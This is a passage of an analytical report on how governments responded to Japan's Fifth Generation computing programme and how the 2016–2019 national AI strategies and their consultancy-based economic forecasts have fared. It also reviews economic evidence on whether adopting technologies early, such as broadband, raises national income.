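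Reviewers repeated the book's message. Lehmann-Haupt (1983) wrote in the New York Times that the book pointed "with a trembling finger" at Japan. A 1984 newspaper article, *Computers that think in Japanese?*, said that success could easily make Japan the world's dominant industrial power, and reported that the book's two authors wanted an American effort on the scale of the space programme. The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race*, though, added the condition "if all goes according to schedule".

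Feigenbaum knew more about the subject than almost anyone and had visited ICOT, but he also had a financial stake in the American response. He had led much of the early work on expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if–then rules, and had co-founded two companies that sold them, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp. Both later received money from the US programme. Even so, he may well have believed everything he wrote.

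In Britain, a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom argued that without a strong information technology industry, the rest of British manufacturing and services would become less efficient. The minister who announced the resulting programme said that "hundreds of thousands of jobs" would depend on the industry, according to Hansard (1983). One peer complained that if the government always took eight months to respond, Britain had little chance against the Japanese. When he asked how much Japan was spending, the government was sure the sum was "fairly substantial" but had no reliable figures beyond those in the committee's report.

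Japan's Fifth Generation programme frightened Washington and also gave officials an argument for more research funding. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the American programme, describes the Fifth Generation as "a lever with which more funding could be pried loose from government". Robert Kahn, who ran computing research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, already wanted more money for the field, whose budget had suffered in the 1970s. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, linked Kahn's ideas to Congress's worries about Japan.

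### Alvey, ESPRIT and MCC

The replies differed in who paid and in how closely they followed Japan:

| Programme | Money | Who paid | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan, 1982–93) | ¥54 billion | Mostly government | Parallel computers that reason by logic |
| Alvey (Britain, 1983–88) | £350 million planned | Government £200 million, industry £150 million | Joint research on chips, software, expert systems and user interfaces |
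| Strategic Computing (US, 1983–93) | $1.0 billion | Defense Department | Machine intelligence for military use |
| ESPRIT, first phase (European Community, 1984–88) | 1.5 billion ECU (the euro's predecessor) | Half Community, half industry | Joint research across borders on chips, software and office and factory systems |
| MCC (US companies, from 1983) | Roughly $50–75 million a year at first | Member companies | Shared long-term research, including AI |

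Departments had to find Britain's £200 million in their existing budgets. Ministers told Parliament that it would not add to existing allocations over the planning period. The Alvey committee had asked the government to pay 90% of the cost of some industrial projects, but ministers cut this to 50% because they feared that companies risking only a tenth of the money would do research for its own sake.

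The National Audit Office's *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology* (1988) examined the British programme's value for money as the work was ending. The trade department and research council also commissioned *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (Guy et al., 1991). In *Look Back in Alvey*, Brian Oakley, Alvey's director until 1987, credits the programme with better cooperation between companies and universities, a pool of highly skilled people, and new techniques in industry. But he concedes that it led to few new commercially successful products, which he blames on high interest rates that discouraged investment. High interest rates probably did some harm, but American and Japanese firms were also better at selling computers, and research grants didn't change that.

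In 1990 Fujitsu, one of the eight companies behind ICOT, bought 80% of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker. The outcome the Alvey committee had feared came about in part, but the Fifth Generation played no role, since Fujitsu's strength was in conventional mainframes.

When the Alvey programme was nearly over, another British committee asked for more money. Stansell's *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project* reports that it wanted $800 million for research and $700 million for applications. The government did not agree, and scaled down the programme from 1988.

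ESPRIT's main success was also cooperation. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, recalls that before the Japanese announcement, European companies and universities had little contact even within one country, and almost none across borders. He thinks the Fifth Generation's main effect outside Japan was to change how governments organised research. But European computer makers kept losing ground to American and Asian ones. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) had a similar weakness. Its member companies lent researchers and paid for joint work in Texas, but found it hard to turn the results into products, and it closed in the early 2000s. Its most famous AI project, Cyc, tried to write down common sense as rules by hand, and its researchers were still adding rules decades later.

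### Strategic Computing

Strategic Computing was the largest of the government responses to focus on AI, and its planners set goals precise enough to check. Kahn thought that research was unpredictable, so he wanted to fund chips, parallel computers and AI software and see what they made possible. Cooper insisted on specific military products with dates, because he didn't think Congress would pay for anything else. The October 1983 plan combined the two approaches. DARPA had asked experts how far their fields could get in five or ten years with enough money, and it put their answers on time lines running to 1993, even though an earlier draft had said that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs", which can't be scheduled.

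Roland and Shiman describe what happened to the main goals:

| Goal | Result by 1993 |
|---|---|
| A robot scout vehicle that drives 50 km cross-country at up to 60 km/h | Cancelled, though university researchers continued with their own vehicles |
| An electronic assistant for fighter pilots | Cancelled after producing some useful parts |
| Battle planning software for the navy | Two working expert systems |
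| Speech and language software | Met or exceeded the goals |
| General expert-system software for many uses | Not achieved |
| Machine intelligence as a whole | Dropped in favour of faster scientific computers |

The record is therefore mixed, and it was worst for expert systems and machine vision, the two technologies that had looked most promising. Roland and Shiman also repeat a claim, without giving a calculation, that software for planning the loading of military transport was useful enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything the programme had spent on AI. A fair calculation would have to subtract what the army could have done with ordinary planning software.

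DARPA never published a review of the whole programme. It commissioned a history from Roland and Shiman, then withdrew the funding because the new head of its computing office thought that a favourable account would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies. Roland and Shiman finished the history without DARPA's money. They conclude that the programme probably spent its money as well as most government research does, but suspect that it was always "a triumph of packaging over substance".

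### Why the payoff did not come

One reason was the hardware. ICOT built machines specially for logic programs, and American companies sold computers designed for Lisp, the language that most AI researchers used. Both were faster at AI work than ordinary computers, but ordinary computers were improving quickly. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote that information technology was doubling in power and halving in price about every two years. At that rate, ordinary computers catch up with a special machine ten times as fast in less than seven years if its design stays the same (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings), and they match its speed per dollar in a little over three. A company that sells a few thousand special machines can't afford to redesign them that often, while the makers of ordinary chips spread the cost over millions. DARPA bought Lisp machines for its researchers just as the field was moving to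 general-purpose workstations.

Specialised hardware can still succeed. The chips that train today's AI models are highly specialised, but they sell in huge numbers and were developed from graphics chips, whose development computer gamers had already funded.

Expert systems could work well on a narrow task, but they were hard to maintain and extend. The computer maker Digital used one called XCON to check that customers' orders contained the right parts, and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. But XCON had thousands of rules, and Digital's engineers had to rewrite many of them every year as the products changed. New rules could also interact unexpectedly with old ones, so the cost of upkeep rose with the size of the system. A system built for one job was also little help with the next. DARPA hoped to build a general version, but its contractors could not get the different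 reasoning methods to work together in one program.

Machine vision was mostly too early. DARPA's planners estimated that the robot vehicle would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second for its vision system, when existing computers managed 30 to 40 million. If computing power doubles every two years, closing that gap of 250 to 3,300 times takes 16 to 23 years, so ordinary computers would have reached the required speed between 1999 and 2007. DARPA was counting on parallel machines to reach it by 1993. In October 2005 a Stanford team's car drove itself about 210 km across the Mojave Desert in a race that DARPA organised. The car used laser sensors and satellite positioning as well as cameras, so the match with the estimate is partly luck. Still, the planners seem to have been roughly right about how much computing the job needed.

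### Direction, timing or technique?

The general direction was sound. Computers that understand speech, translate and answer questions in ordinary language now exist, and they run on thousands of processors working in parallel, as MITI's planners expected. Critics do point to networking as a missed alternative. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, notes that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no funding while Strategic Computing spent huge sums on AI. Kahn, who had helped to design the internet's protocols, considered networking central to Strategic Computing, but a colleague kept it out. American taxpayers still paid for networks through other budgets, so the omission hurt the programme more than the country.

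Researchers in the 1980s mostly tried to write knowledge down as rules, which was the wrong technique. Modern AI systems learn from examples using neural networks, which are large webs of simple units whose connections the computer adjusts during training. Some researchers were already working on these networks in the 1980s. Kunihiko Fukushima at NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, published a design in 1980 that anticipated the networks later used to recognise images, but ICOT built its project around logic. In the United States, Roland and Shiman report that a revival of brain-inspired computing influenced Strategic Computing in the late 1980s, then faded before the programme ended.

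Japan would probably not have succeeded by 1992 even if it had backed Fukushima's approach instead. Neural networks began to beat other methods at recognising images only in 2012, when researchers had over a million labelled pictures and graphics chips fast enough to learn from them, neither of which existed in the 1980s. *ARPA and SCI*, another review of the American history, likewise suggests that many of the goals were premature. Bad timing is enough to explain why the payoff didn't arrive on schedule. The choice of technique matters more for the claim that early adopters gain a lead, because a country that had mastered logic programming by 1992 would have led in a method that the rest of the world was about to abandon.

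### What the programmes left behind

The programmes did leave useful things behind, mostly ones that weren't in the headlines:

- **People.** About 100 young engineers worked on the Fifth Generation, and Alvey and Strategic Computing trained many more.
- **Parallel computing.** DARPA's money helped to show that machines with very large numbers of processors could do real work, although they were hard to program. One of the main suppliers, Thinking Machines, went bankrupt in 1994.
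- **Chip design.** DARPA ran a service called MOSIS that made small batches of chips for universities, so that students could test their own designs. It began before Strategic Computing, which kept it going.
- **Vision and driving.** At Carnegie Mellon University, which had DARPA funding, a student called Dean Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer a van in the late 1980s.

Nobody has put a reliable value on the programmes' indirect benefits. Some would have happened anyway, since companies were also building parallel computers. But the people the programmes trained are probably worth more than one would guess from the failed products, because they can switch to a better technique when it appears.

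### Did standing aside cost anyone the lead?

Japan started first but didn't gain the lead. Roland and Shiman report that America's advantage over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade. The United States was well ahead when it started, though supporters of Strategic Computing could argue that its advantage grew because it answered Japan's challenge, and it did spend more than twice as much as Japan. Roland and Shiman also credit chip and computer makers, other government programmes, Microsoft and even the entertainment industry. They note that some of the programme's own supporters thought Japan was on the wrong path before America had mobilised.

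Countries that spent little on AI in the 1980s are a better test of the warning. Canada had nothing on the scale of Alvey or the Fifth Generation, but a modest research institute helped to bring Geoffrey Hinton to Toronto in 1987. In 2012 he and two students built the image-recognition program that set off the current boom. China spent very little and is now the main rival to the United States. Neither country seems to have suffered lasting harm from its low spending. Canada's research lead didn't give it the largest AI companies, since Google bought Hinton's firm within months of the 2012 breakthrough.

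This is only a handful of countries, and many other things happened to them in between. Britain may have gained from Alvey in a way that nobody can trace, if the people it trained helped to keep British universities strong in AI until DeepMind started in London in 2010. Still, Feigenbaum and McCorduck claimed that latecomers would be at a decisive disadvantage by the mid-1990s, and that clearly didn't happen, because the technology didn't work well enough to give early adopters the advantage they expected.

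## How have the AI strategies of 2016 to 2019 fared against their own figures?

After neural networks began to beat other methods at recognising images in 2012, governments started writing AI strategies again. The United States published a research plan in 2016, Canada and China followed in 2017, and Britain, France, Germany, India, South Korea and the EU had strategies by the end of 2019. Britain, India and South Korea forecast how much AI would add to their economies, while China set goals for the size of its AI industry and the EU set goals for investment. The deadlines for some of the Chinese and European goals have passed. The economic forecasts run to 2030 or 2035, so they can only be compared with progress so far.

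### The headline figures and their origins

China's State Council published its AI plan in July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan set targets for the "core" AI industry of more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. The targets for related industries were more than 1, 5 and 10 trillion yuan by the same dates. The plan also aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

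Britain used two forecasts within about six months. Hall and Pesenti (2017), in *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK*, an independent review for the government, put the gain from AI at $814 billion (about £630 billion) by 2035. The figure came from Purdy and Daugherty's *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth*, a study by Accenture and Frontier Economics, which forecast that the British economy would be 25% larger with AI than without it. In April 2018 the UK government (2018) announced a "Sector Deal" with the AI industry and put the opportunity at £232 billion, or 10% of GDP, by 2030. Information Age's *Artificial intelligence could add '£232BN to UK GDP by 2030'* attributes this forecast to the accountancy and consulting firm PwC. If both forecasts started from the same baseline, both could be right only if AI added about 2.7% a year to British output between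 2030 and 2035, on top of ordinary growth.

Like the EU's €113.1 billion for 5G, the PwC figure was later stated with more certainty. PwC said that GDP "could be" around 10% higher. The UK government's *Introduction to Sector Deals* (2017) said that by one estimate AI "will add £232 billion". The digital minister was more careful in *Margot James' statement on AI Sector Deal*, which gave the 10% as a potential gain "if adoption is widespread".

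India's case is similar. NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 discussion paper from the Indian government's policy think tank, used Accenture's estimate that AI could raise the country's annual growth by 1.3 percentage points by 2035. *India's Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published later on the government's investor website IndBiz, attributed both the 1.3 points and a gain of $957 billion to NITI Aayog, although IndBiz (2017) had reported that both figures came from Accenture.

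In its December 2019 strategy, South Korea promised an "economic effect" of up to 455 trillion won by 2030, more than a fifth of the country's 2019 GDP. The phrase could mean sales, GDP or benefits to consumers. McKinsey had supplied a figure of about 460 trillion won for a government plan in 2016, so the 2019 figure probably has the same origin.

| Strategy | Headline figure | Due | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
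| China, 2017 | Core AI industry above 150 billion, 400 billion and 1 trillion yuan | 2020, 2025, 2030 | Government goals |
| UK review, 2017 | $814 billion added to the economy | 2035 | Accenture and Frontier Economics |
| UK Sector Deal, 2018 | £232 billion, or 10% of GDP | 2030 | PwC |
| India, 2018 | 1.3 points of extra growth a year, or $957 billion | 2035 | Accenture |
| EU, 2018 | €20 billion of investment in total, then €20 billion a year | 2020, then yearly to 2030 | No documented basis |
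| South Korea, 2019 | Up to 455 trillion won | 2030 | Probably McKinsey |

Every economic forecast in the table therefore seems to lead back to one of three consultancies. Smaller estimates were available. PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018), the technical report behind its forecasts, describes a 2016 Analysis Group study, funded by Facebook, which estimated that AI would bring the world $149–295 billion a year over ten years. PwC's figure for 2030 was up to $15.7 trillion, more than fifty times as much. None of these strategies used the smaller estimate as its headline figure.

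### How PwC got from tasks to GDP

According to its technical report, PwC began its forecast with a study of which jobs in each industry machines could take over by 2030. It then estimated how much AI-related equipment firms would buy, partly with the wages they saved, and how much more each remaining worker would produce as a result.

An invented industry shows the arithmetic. It has 100 workers on £30,000 a year, with £10,000 of AI-related equipment each, or £1 million in all. Machines take over 20 jobs, which saves £600,000 in wages. If the industry spends 20% of that on AI, it buys £120,000 of equipment. Past trends suggest another £200,000 of AI to help the remaining staff. The 80 workers then have £1.32 million of equipment, or £16,500 each, 65% more than before. PwC's rule is

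rise in labour productivity = β × rise in AI equipment per worker,

where β is 0.21 for Northern Europe and 0.94 for China. The same changes would therefore raise productivity by about 14% in a Northern European industry and 61% in a Chinese one.

So a lot depends on β, and the evidence for it is weak. PwC estimated it from data for 1997 to 2015, when few firms used AI. It measured software, databases, computers and machinery instead, and assumed that AI would affect productivity in the same way. It kept estimates that it could not statistically distinguish from zero and raised negative ones to zero.

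The larger part of the forecast comes from consumer demand rather than from productivity. PwC expected people to buy more because AI would make products better and more personal. With the research organisation Fraunhofer, it collected nearly 300 possible uses of AI and scored each from 1 to 5 on criteria such as personalisation and quality. It valued the personalisation scores using a survey in which consumers were willing to pay about 25% more, on average, for a personalised product. For quality, it asked its own economists what each score was worth, a step that PwC admits was less robust than the others.

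PwC then spread the gains over time along an S-curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. It placed the upturn in about 2021 or 2022, and later in countries that scored lower on an index of innovation. It then put everything into a model of the world economy, in which households, firms and governments trade with each other. In the model, firms that profit from AI attract competitors, prices fall, and people buy more. The projected world GDP in 2030 was $114 trillion without new AI and up to 14% higher with it.

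For Northern Europe, which includes Britain, the total projected gain was 9.9% of GDP. Productivity accounted for 2.3 points, and better products and the competition they would set off accounted for the other 7.6. More than three-quarters of the gain therefore rests on the part of the model with the least evidence behind it. The government later paid PwC for a new estimate, the Government Office for Science's *The wider economic impacts of emerging technologies in the UK* (2024), which set out to measure gains through productivity.

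PwC described its results as the potential "size of the economic prize", assuming everything else in the economy went as expected. It also tested a slower scenario, in which the world took until 2040 to reach the level of adoption planned for 2030. The gain in 2030 would still be $11.2 trillion, so a ten-year delay would reduce that year's gain by less than a third. Much of the loss would be temporary, since PwC doesn't claim that AI changes long-run growth. Countries that adopted early would have some advantage in the model because they would sell AI products to the others, but the model gives little support to the idea that slow countries never recover.

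Purdy and Daugherty's model for Accenture (2016) instead treats AI as a "new factor of production", something that produces output in its own right, as labour and machinery do. This assumption strongly affects their forecast. They predicted that AI would make the American economy 35% larger in 2035 than it would otherwise have been. By PwC's breakdown, about 31 of those 35 points come from automation and from AI that adds to labour and capital, and only 3.8 come from the general gain in efficiency that economists usually expect from a new technology. The model also assumes that AI will reach half of its technical potential to replace human work, and that employment stays constant in the long run.

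In September 2018, McKinsey forecast that AI would add $13 trillion to global output by 2030, or about 1.2% a year. It assumed that around 70% of companies would be using at least one kind of AI by then. It also estimated that leading countries could gain an extra 20–25% in net economic benefits, compared with only 5–15% for developing countries.

The three firms used different models, but each started from an estimate of how much work machines could technically do and then assumed a rate of adoption. If experts in 2016 were too optimistic about what machines could do or how quickly firms would buy them, all three forecasts would be too high. Their agreement that the gains would be large is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

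### China's industry goals

By official figures, China's core AI industry reached three times its 2025 goal and passed its 2030 goal five years early. In December 2025 the industry ministry put the industry above 1 trillion yuan for the year, according to Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025). By January the ministry's estimate was more than 1.2 trillion, as Caixin's *China’s AI Industry Tops $172 Billion as Manufacturing Integration Accelerates* (2026) reported, and the minister repeated that figure in March (Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026)).

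Another official source gives a lower number. According to an article on the Chinese Academy of Engineering's website (2026), the statistics bureau said the core industry would grow nearly 30% in 2026, to more than 1.2 trillion yuan. That implies about 925 billion yuan in 2025, still more than double the 2025 goal but slightly short of the 2030 goal.

It is harder to tell whether the total still covers the same things as in 2017. The plan sets goals for the "core" industry without defining it or giving a starting figure, and an official series that applies one definition from 2017 to 2025 is hard to find. Caixin's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) quoted an outside estimate of 15.2 billion yuan for 2017. The industry would have had to grow by about 73% a year to get from there to 1.2 trillion yuan by 2025. The China Academy of Information and Communications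 Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, puts growth in 2025, a boom year, at 40%. The 2017 estimate and the current figure probably count different things.

Estimates for 2020 also varied widely. The research firm iResearch put the core industry at about 151 billion yuan, which would just meet the goal, while CAICT put the AI industry at about 303 billion. For related industries, iResearch estimated about 570 billion, far below the goal of 1 trillion.

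The current total may include activity that the planners would have called "related". Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) reports CAICT's figure, also 1.2 trillion yuan, as the size of the AI industry, without the word "core". CAICT's definition runs from infrastructure and models to applications, which make up 55% of the total. Without applications, about 540 billion yuan remains, which is still enough to meet China's 2025 goal. China passed its 2030 goal only if applications count as part of the core.

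These are also goals for the size of an industry, which is a poor measure of the payoff. China's GDP was about 140 trillion yuan in 2025, so an AI industry of 1.2 trillion yuan is less than 1% of it, and its share would be smaller still if that figure measures sales rather than value added. The plan also set a goal for AI to be the main driving force of China's industrial upgrading by 2025, but included no measure of that. The official announcements include no total to compare with the goal of 5 trillion yuan for related industries, so both claims count as unmeasured.

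The plan probably deserves some credit for the industry's growth, because it showed local governments and companies what Beijing wanted and promised support. But Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already investing in AI, and the industry also boomed in the United States, where the government set no such goals. By 2025 China did reach a world-leading position in at least one field, openly released AI models. Its models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times in total, according to the article on the Chinese Academy of Engineering's website.

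### The EU's €20 billion

The EU exceeded its first AI investment target of €20 billion in public and private money over 2018–2020. But according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024), its investment gap with the United States more than doubled over the same period. The EU met the target without achieving the target's purpose, which was to make Europe the world's leading region for advanced and trustworthy AI.

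The auditors found no documented assessment justifying the €20 billion target, and nothing specifying how to measure it. The Commission knew how far behind Europe was, since an outside study had put AI investment in 2016 at €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. It kept the target in its 2021 plan, even though American investment had grown much faster since.

The Commission roughly met its own research budget target of €1.5 billion for 2018–2020, but fell €600 million short of its €2 billion target for 2021–22 because the EU adopted its main research programme late, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find*.

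The auditors could not say what the money had achieved, because the Commission had set no targets for results. It had planned to track start-ups, jobs, patents and innovations, but never established a regularly updated set of indicators. It had no comparable data for 2022 or 2023, and Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, began collecting figures on firms' use of AI only in 2021. The annual reviews promised in the 2018 plan did not take place. The auditors surveyed the 27 national authorities in charge of AI policy, and of the 20 that replied, only nine had set multi-year public spending targets.

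The auditors' report is the most useful official evaluation of an early AI strategy, but it uses a narrow standard. They criticised the investment target as unambitious because the United States was spending more. Nobody had collected the data to show whether Europe would have gained much by matching American spending.

Other governments evaluated less. The UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* (2019) reported progress on skills, research and ethics, and repeated the £232 billion forecast without trying to measure how much of it had materialised. The government withdrew that document in June 2025, more than four years before the forecast's target date. India's strategy had little follow-up until the government launched its IndiaAI Mission in 2024, according to *NITI Aayog's new AI report projects $600 billion GDP boost by 2035* on the trade site AI Spectrum India.

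### Are the 2030 and 2035 forecasts on course?

PwC's forecast that AI would add £232 billion to Britain's GDP by 2030 is the easiest to check. A gain of 10% between 2017 and 2030 works out at about 0.7% a year on top of ordinary growth. If the gain had built up evenly, GDP would have been about 6% higher by 2025 than without new AI. PwC expected a slow start, so 4% or 5% may be a fairer estimate.

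British GDP grew by about 1% a year over those eight years. Accenture had forecast 2.5% a year without AI and 3.9% with it. Brexit, the pandemic and an energy crisis all came after the forecasts and could have hidden a gain from AI. But if AI had already added 4% or 5% to GDP, growth without it would have been only about half a percent a year, which is hard to believe when official statisticians found only about 9% of British firms using AI in 2023.

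AI could still raise British GDP by 10% by 2030, but total growth would have to rise from about 1% a year to about 2.7%. That assumes AI had already raised GDP by 1% by 2025, which is generous, and would add about 1.7 percentage points a year for the next five years. The AI industry's own growth won't be enough. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) puts the value added by British AI companies at £11.8 billion, about 5% of the forecast gain. Most of the rest would have to come from other firms that use AI and from the better products that PwC forecast.

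Accenture's forecasts for other countries have a similar problem with their baselines. Accenture's *Artificial Intelligence Poised to Accelerate China's Annual Growth Rate* (2017) predicted that AI would raise Chinese growth from 6.3% to 7.9% by 2035. China grew by 5% in 2025, below the rate Accenture expected without AI. For the United States, Accenture predicted a rise from 2.6% to 4.6%. American growth has averaged about 2.5% a year since 2017, close to the forecast without AI. Neither country shows the predicted acceleration yet, but the forecasts are for 2035, so these figures can't refute them.

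India's rapid growth since the pandemic does not show that AI has helped. The economy shrank by almost 6% in 2020–21 and then rebounded, and swings of that size would hide an extra 1.3 percentage points of growth a year. The $957 billion forecast should be judged only in 2035, although NITI Aayog has since issued new estimates with McKinsey's help.

South Korea has no published running total to compare with the 455 trillion won forecast in its 2019 strategy. Its companies are making money from AI by selling memory chips to the firms that build AI data centres. SK Hynix, the leading maker of the type of memory these centres use, introduced it in 2013, six years before the strategy. This gain comes from supplying chips to the world, and it would probably have happened even if few Korean firms had used AI themselves.

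All of these forecasts came before generative AI, the systems that write text and code and make images. PwC first published its global forecast in June 2017, the same month that Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. PwC excluded technologies that nobody had yet conceived of, and its examples were mostly applications such as self-driving cars, product recommendations and personalised healthcare. It also repeated Gartner's prediction that AI tools would save half a billion people two hours a day in 2018. That didn't happen, though PwC's own model gave time savings almost no weight.

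China's planners came a little closer, since they wanted research on models centred on natural language understanding. But this was one item in a long list that also included swarm intelligence and brain-inspired computing.

If British GDP is 10% higher in 2030 because of chatbots and coding agents, the payoff claim will count as met, even though PwC will have been largely wrong about the cause of the gain. The result would then be weak evidence that the same method can forecast the next technology.

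### Did the countries that published early pull ahead?

The EU offers a rough test because its members share a market and Eurostat asks their firms the same questions. By June 2019, ten members had published AI strategies: Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Portugal, Sweden and Britain, which has since left. In Eurostat's 2024 survey, an average of about 18% of firms in the remaining nine used AI, compared with about 13% in the other 18 members.

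The gap was already there in 2021, when the early group averaged about 12% and the late group about 6%, so it may not be a reward for being early. Since then, use has doubled in the late group and grown by half in the early group. Denmark and Finland, which raise the early group's average considerably, were among Europe's most digital economies before anyone wrote an AI strategy. Countries with many technology firms and capable ministries probably both publish plans and adopt AI sooner.

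Both groups include many exceptions. Czechia, France, Lithuania and Portugal published early and were below the EU average of 13.5% in 2024. Austria, Belgium, the Netherlands and Slovenia published later and were all above 20%. The best evidence that having a strategy helps is that Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Romania, which still had none in mid-2023, were all below the average. But Bulgaria and Romania are among the EU's poorest members, and their firms also lag in older technologies such as cloud computing.

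Canada, often credited with the first national AI strategy, focused on research. Statistics Canada found that about 12% of businesses were using AI to produce goods or deliver services in mid-2025. Its survey differs from Eurostat's, so Canadian and European rates can't be compared precisely, but nothing suggests that Canadian firms gained a head start in using AI.

Investment doesn't closely follow the dates of strategies either. The European Court of Auditors reports that private investment in AI has been higher in the United States and China than in the EU since 2015, before any of these governments had a strategy. Within the EU, France and Germany announced the most public money. France set aside €1.5 billion for 2018–2022 and another €1.5 billion for 2022–2025, yet its firms use AI less than the EU average. France has done better at attracting AI companies. Three former researchers from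 Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral, the EU's best-known developer of AI models, in Paris in 2023.

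## Which technologies did reward countries that adopted them early?

Few countries in the cases so far pulled ahead by moving early, but those cases cover a handful of technologies over a few decades. In data spanning two centuries, countries that were slow to adopt steamships, telephones and electricity are mostly poorer today than countries that adopted them quickly. This is the strongest evidence that adopting late is costly. Broadband and mobile phones have paid off too, and economists have tried to measure by how much. It is less clear that a country gains from using a technology before its neighbours, rather than simply from using it.

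### Two centuries of adoption lags

An adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) used data from 1820 to 2003 to estimate these lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries. The technologies included shipping, railways, cars, telephones, electricity and the internet.

Records of when a technology arrived in a country are often poor, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew. In their model, use rises steeply just after a technology arrives and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still steep probably started late. By this method, the United States took up steam and motor ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. But the method often fails. Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 country-technology pairs but dropped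 about a third of the estimates, mostly because the estimated date was more than ten years before the technology was invented.

The average lag was 47 years, which became 45 in the published version of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). To see what such lags might cost, Comin and Hobijn used a standard growth model in which

ln(US income ÷ country's income) = g ÷ (1 − α) × (country's lag − US lag).

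Here income is GDP per head, g is the yearly growth of productivity (1.4%), and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital (0.3). Each extra year of lag therefore lowers income by about 2%, and a country 20 years behind the United States would be about a third poorer. Across 123 countries, the predicted income gaps were about a quarter as large as the real ones. The paper's main finding, that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income, is based on this comparison.

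The 2% loss applies to a country that is a year late in adopting every technology, because the formula uses the average lag across all technologies. The model treats the effect of any single technology on the whole economy as negligible, so this research doesn't support the claim that a country would lose 10% by adopting one technology five years late.

The other difficulty is cause and effect, as it was with the e-government rankings. To estimate the lags, Comin and Hobijn had to assume that income affects the adoption of each technology and not the reverse. They then calculated how large the income gaps would be if lags were the only cause. The quarter is an estimate of how much lags could explain, and doesn't prove that they do. In *Technology and Economic Development*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) plotted income against telegrams in 1900, telephones in 1950 and internet use in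 2000. They found the same pattern each time, but warned that the correlations "by no means establish a causal role" for technology.

The histories of individual countries make it more plausible that adopting technology raises incomes, but they also weaken the claim that late adopters stay behind. Japan's income per head rose from 42% of the OECD average in 1870 to 26% above it by 1980, after Japan had closed its technology gap with the West. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan were often slower than sub-Saharan Africa to adopt technologies invented before 1950, but they adopted newer ones about as fast as rich countries did. Their income per head grew by around 6% a year from 1960 to 1995.

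Lags have also become much shorter. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the research to 31 technologies and found average lags of 117 years for cotton-spinning spindles but only two years for 4G. As lags shrink, how much a country uses a technology after adopting it matters more. *If Technology Has Arrived* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) attributes a significant part of the widening income gap in the nineteenth century to lags, but the widening in the twentieth to how intensively countries used what they had adopted. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies at 53% of the intensity of rich ones. The figure for 4G is 135%, but it is based on how many people live within range of a signal, which the scoring used for the earlier cases counts as rollout rather than use.

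### Broadband

Economists have studied broadband more closely than most technologies. *Broadband Infrastructure and Economic Growth* (Czernich, Falck and colleagues, 2011) found that when the share of people with broadband rose by 10 percentage points in OECD countries between 1996 and 2007, annual growth in income per head was 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points higher.

Fast growth may bring more broadband, as it brought 5G to Ford's counties, so Czernich and colleagues needed differences in broadband that growth had not caused. Early broadband ran over telephone lines and television cables that countries had laid for other reasons. Czernich and colleagues used the size of those old networks to predict how far broadband could spread, and estimated its effect on growth from the predicted part only. The size of the old networks did not predict the spread of mobile phones and computers, as it would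 have if countries with larger networks were just quicker to adopt technology in general.

The method is much better than a simple correlation, but the result is too large to take at face value. At these rates, going from no broadband to 20% would raise a country's annual growth by 1.8 to 3 percentage points, which is about as much as rich countries usually grow in total. The Ifo Institute's summary of the research, *Broadband infrastructure and knowledge-based economic growth* (2009), also gives a more believable estimate, that income per head was on average 2.7–3.9% higher after a country introduced broadband than before.

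Later studies mostly found less:

- Madden, Mayer and Wu (2016), in *Broadband and economic growth*, found no significant effect of broadband's spread in their preferred model. Only six low-income countries with very little broadband gained, and most of the gain came within a year.
- Stanley, Doucouliagos and Steel (2018), in *Does ICT Generate Economic Growth?*, combined 466 estimates from 59 studies and corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive results. Landlines and mobile phones had helped growth, with mobiles about twice as strong, but there was little evidence that the internet had.
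- Cai and Wu studied Chinese cities from 2005 to 2019. Where the growth of broadband penetration was 10 points higher, income per head grew by 0.4 points more, less than half of the lowest estimate by Czernich and colleagues.
- Briglauer, Cambini and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Benefits of New Broadband Network Coverage and Service Adoption*, covered 32 OECD countries up to 2020. When 1% more people took up fixed broadband, GDP per head rose by about 0.03%, and for mobile broadband by about 0.1%.

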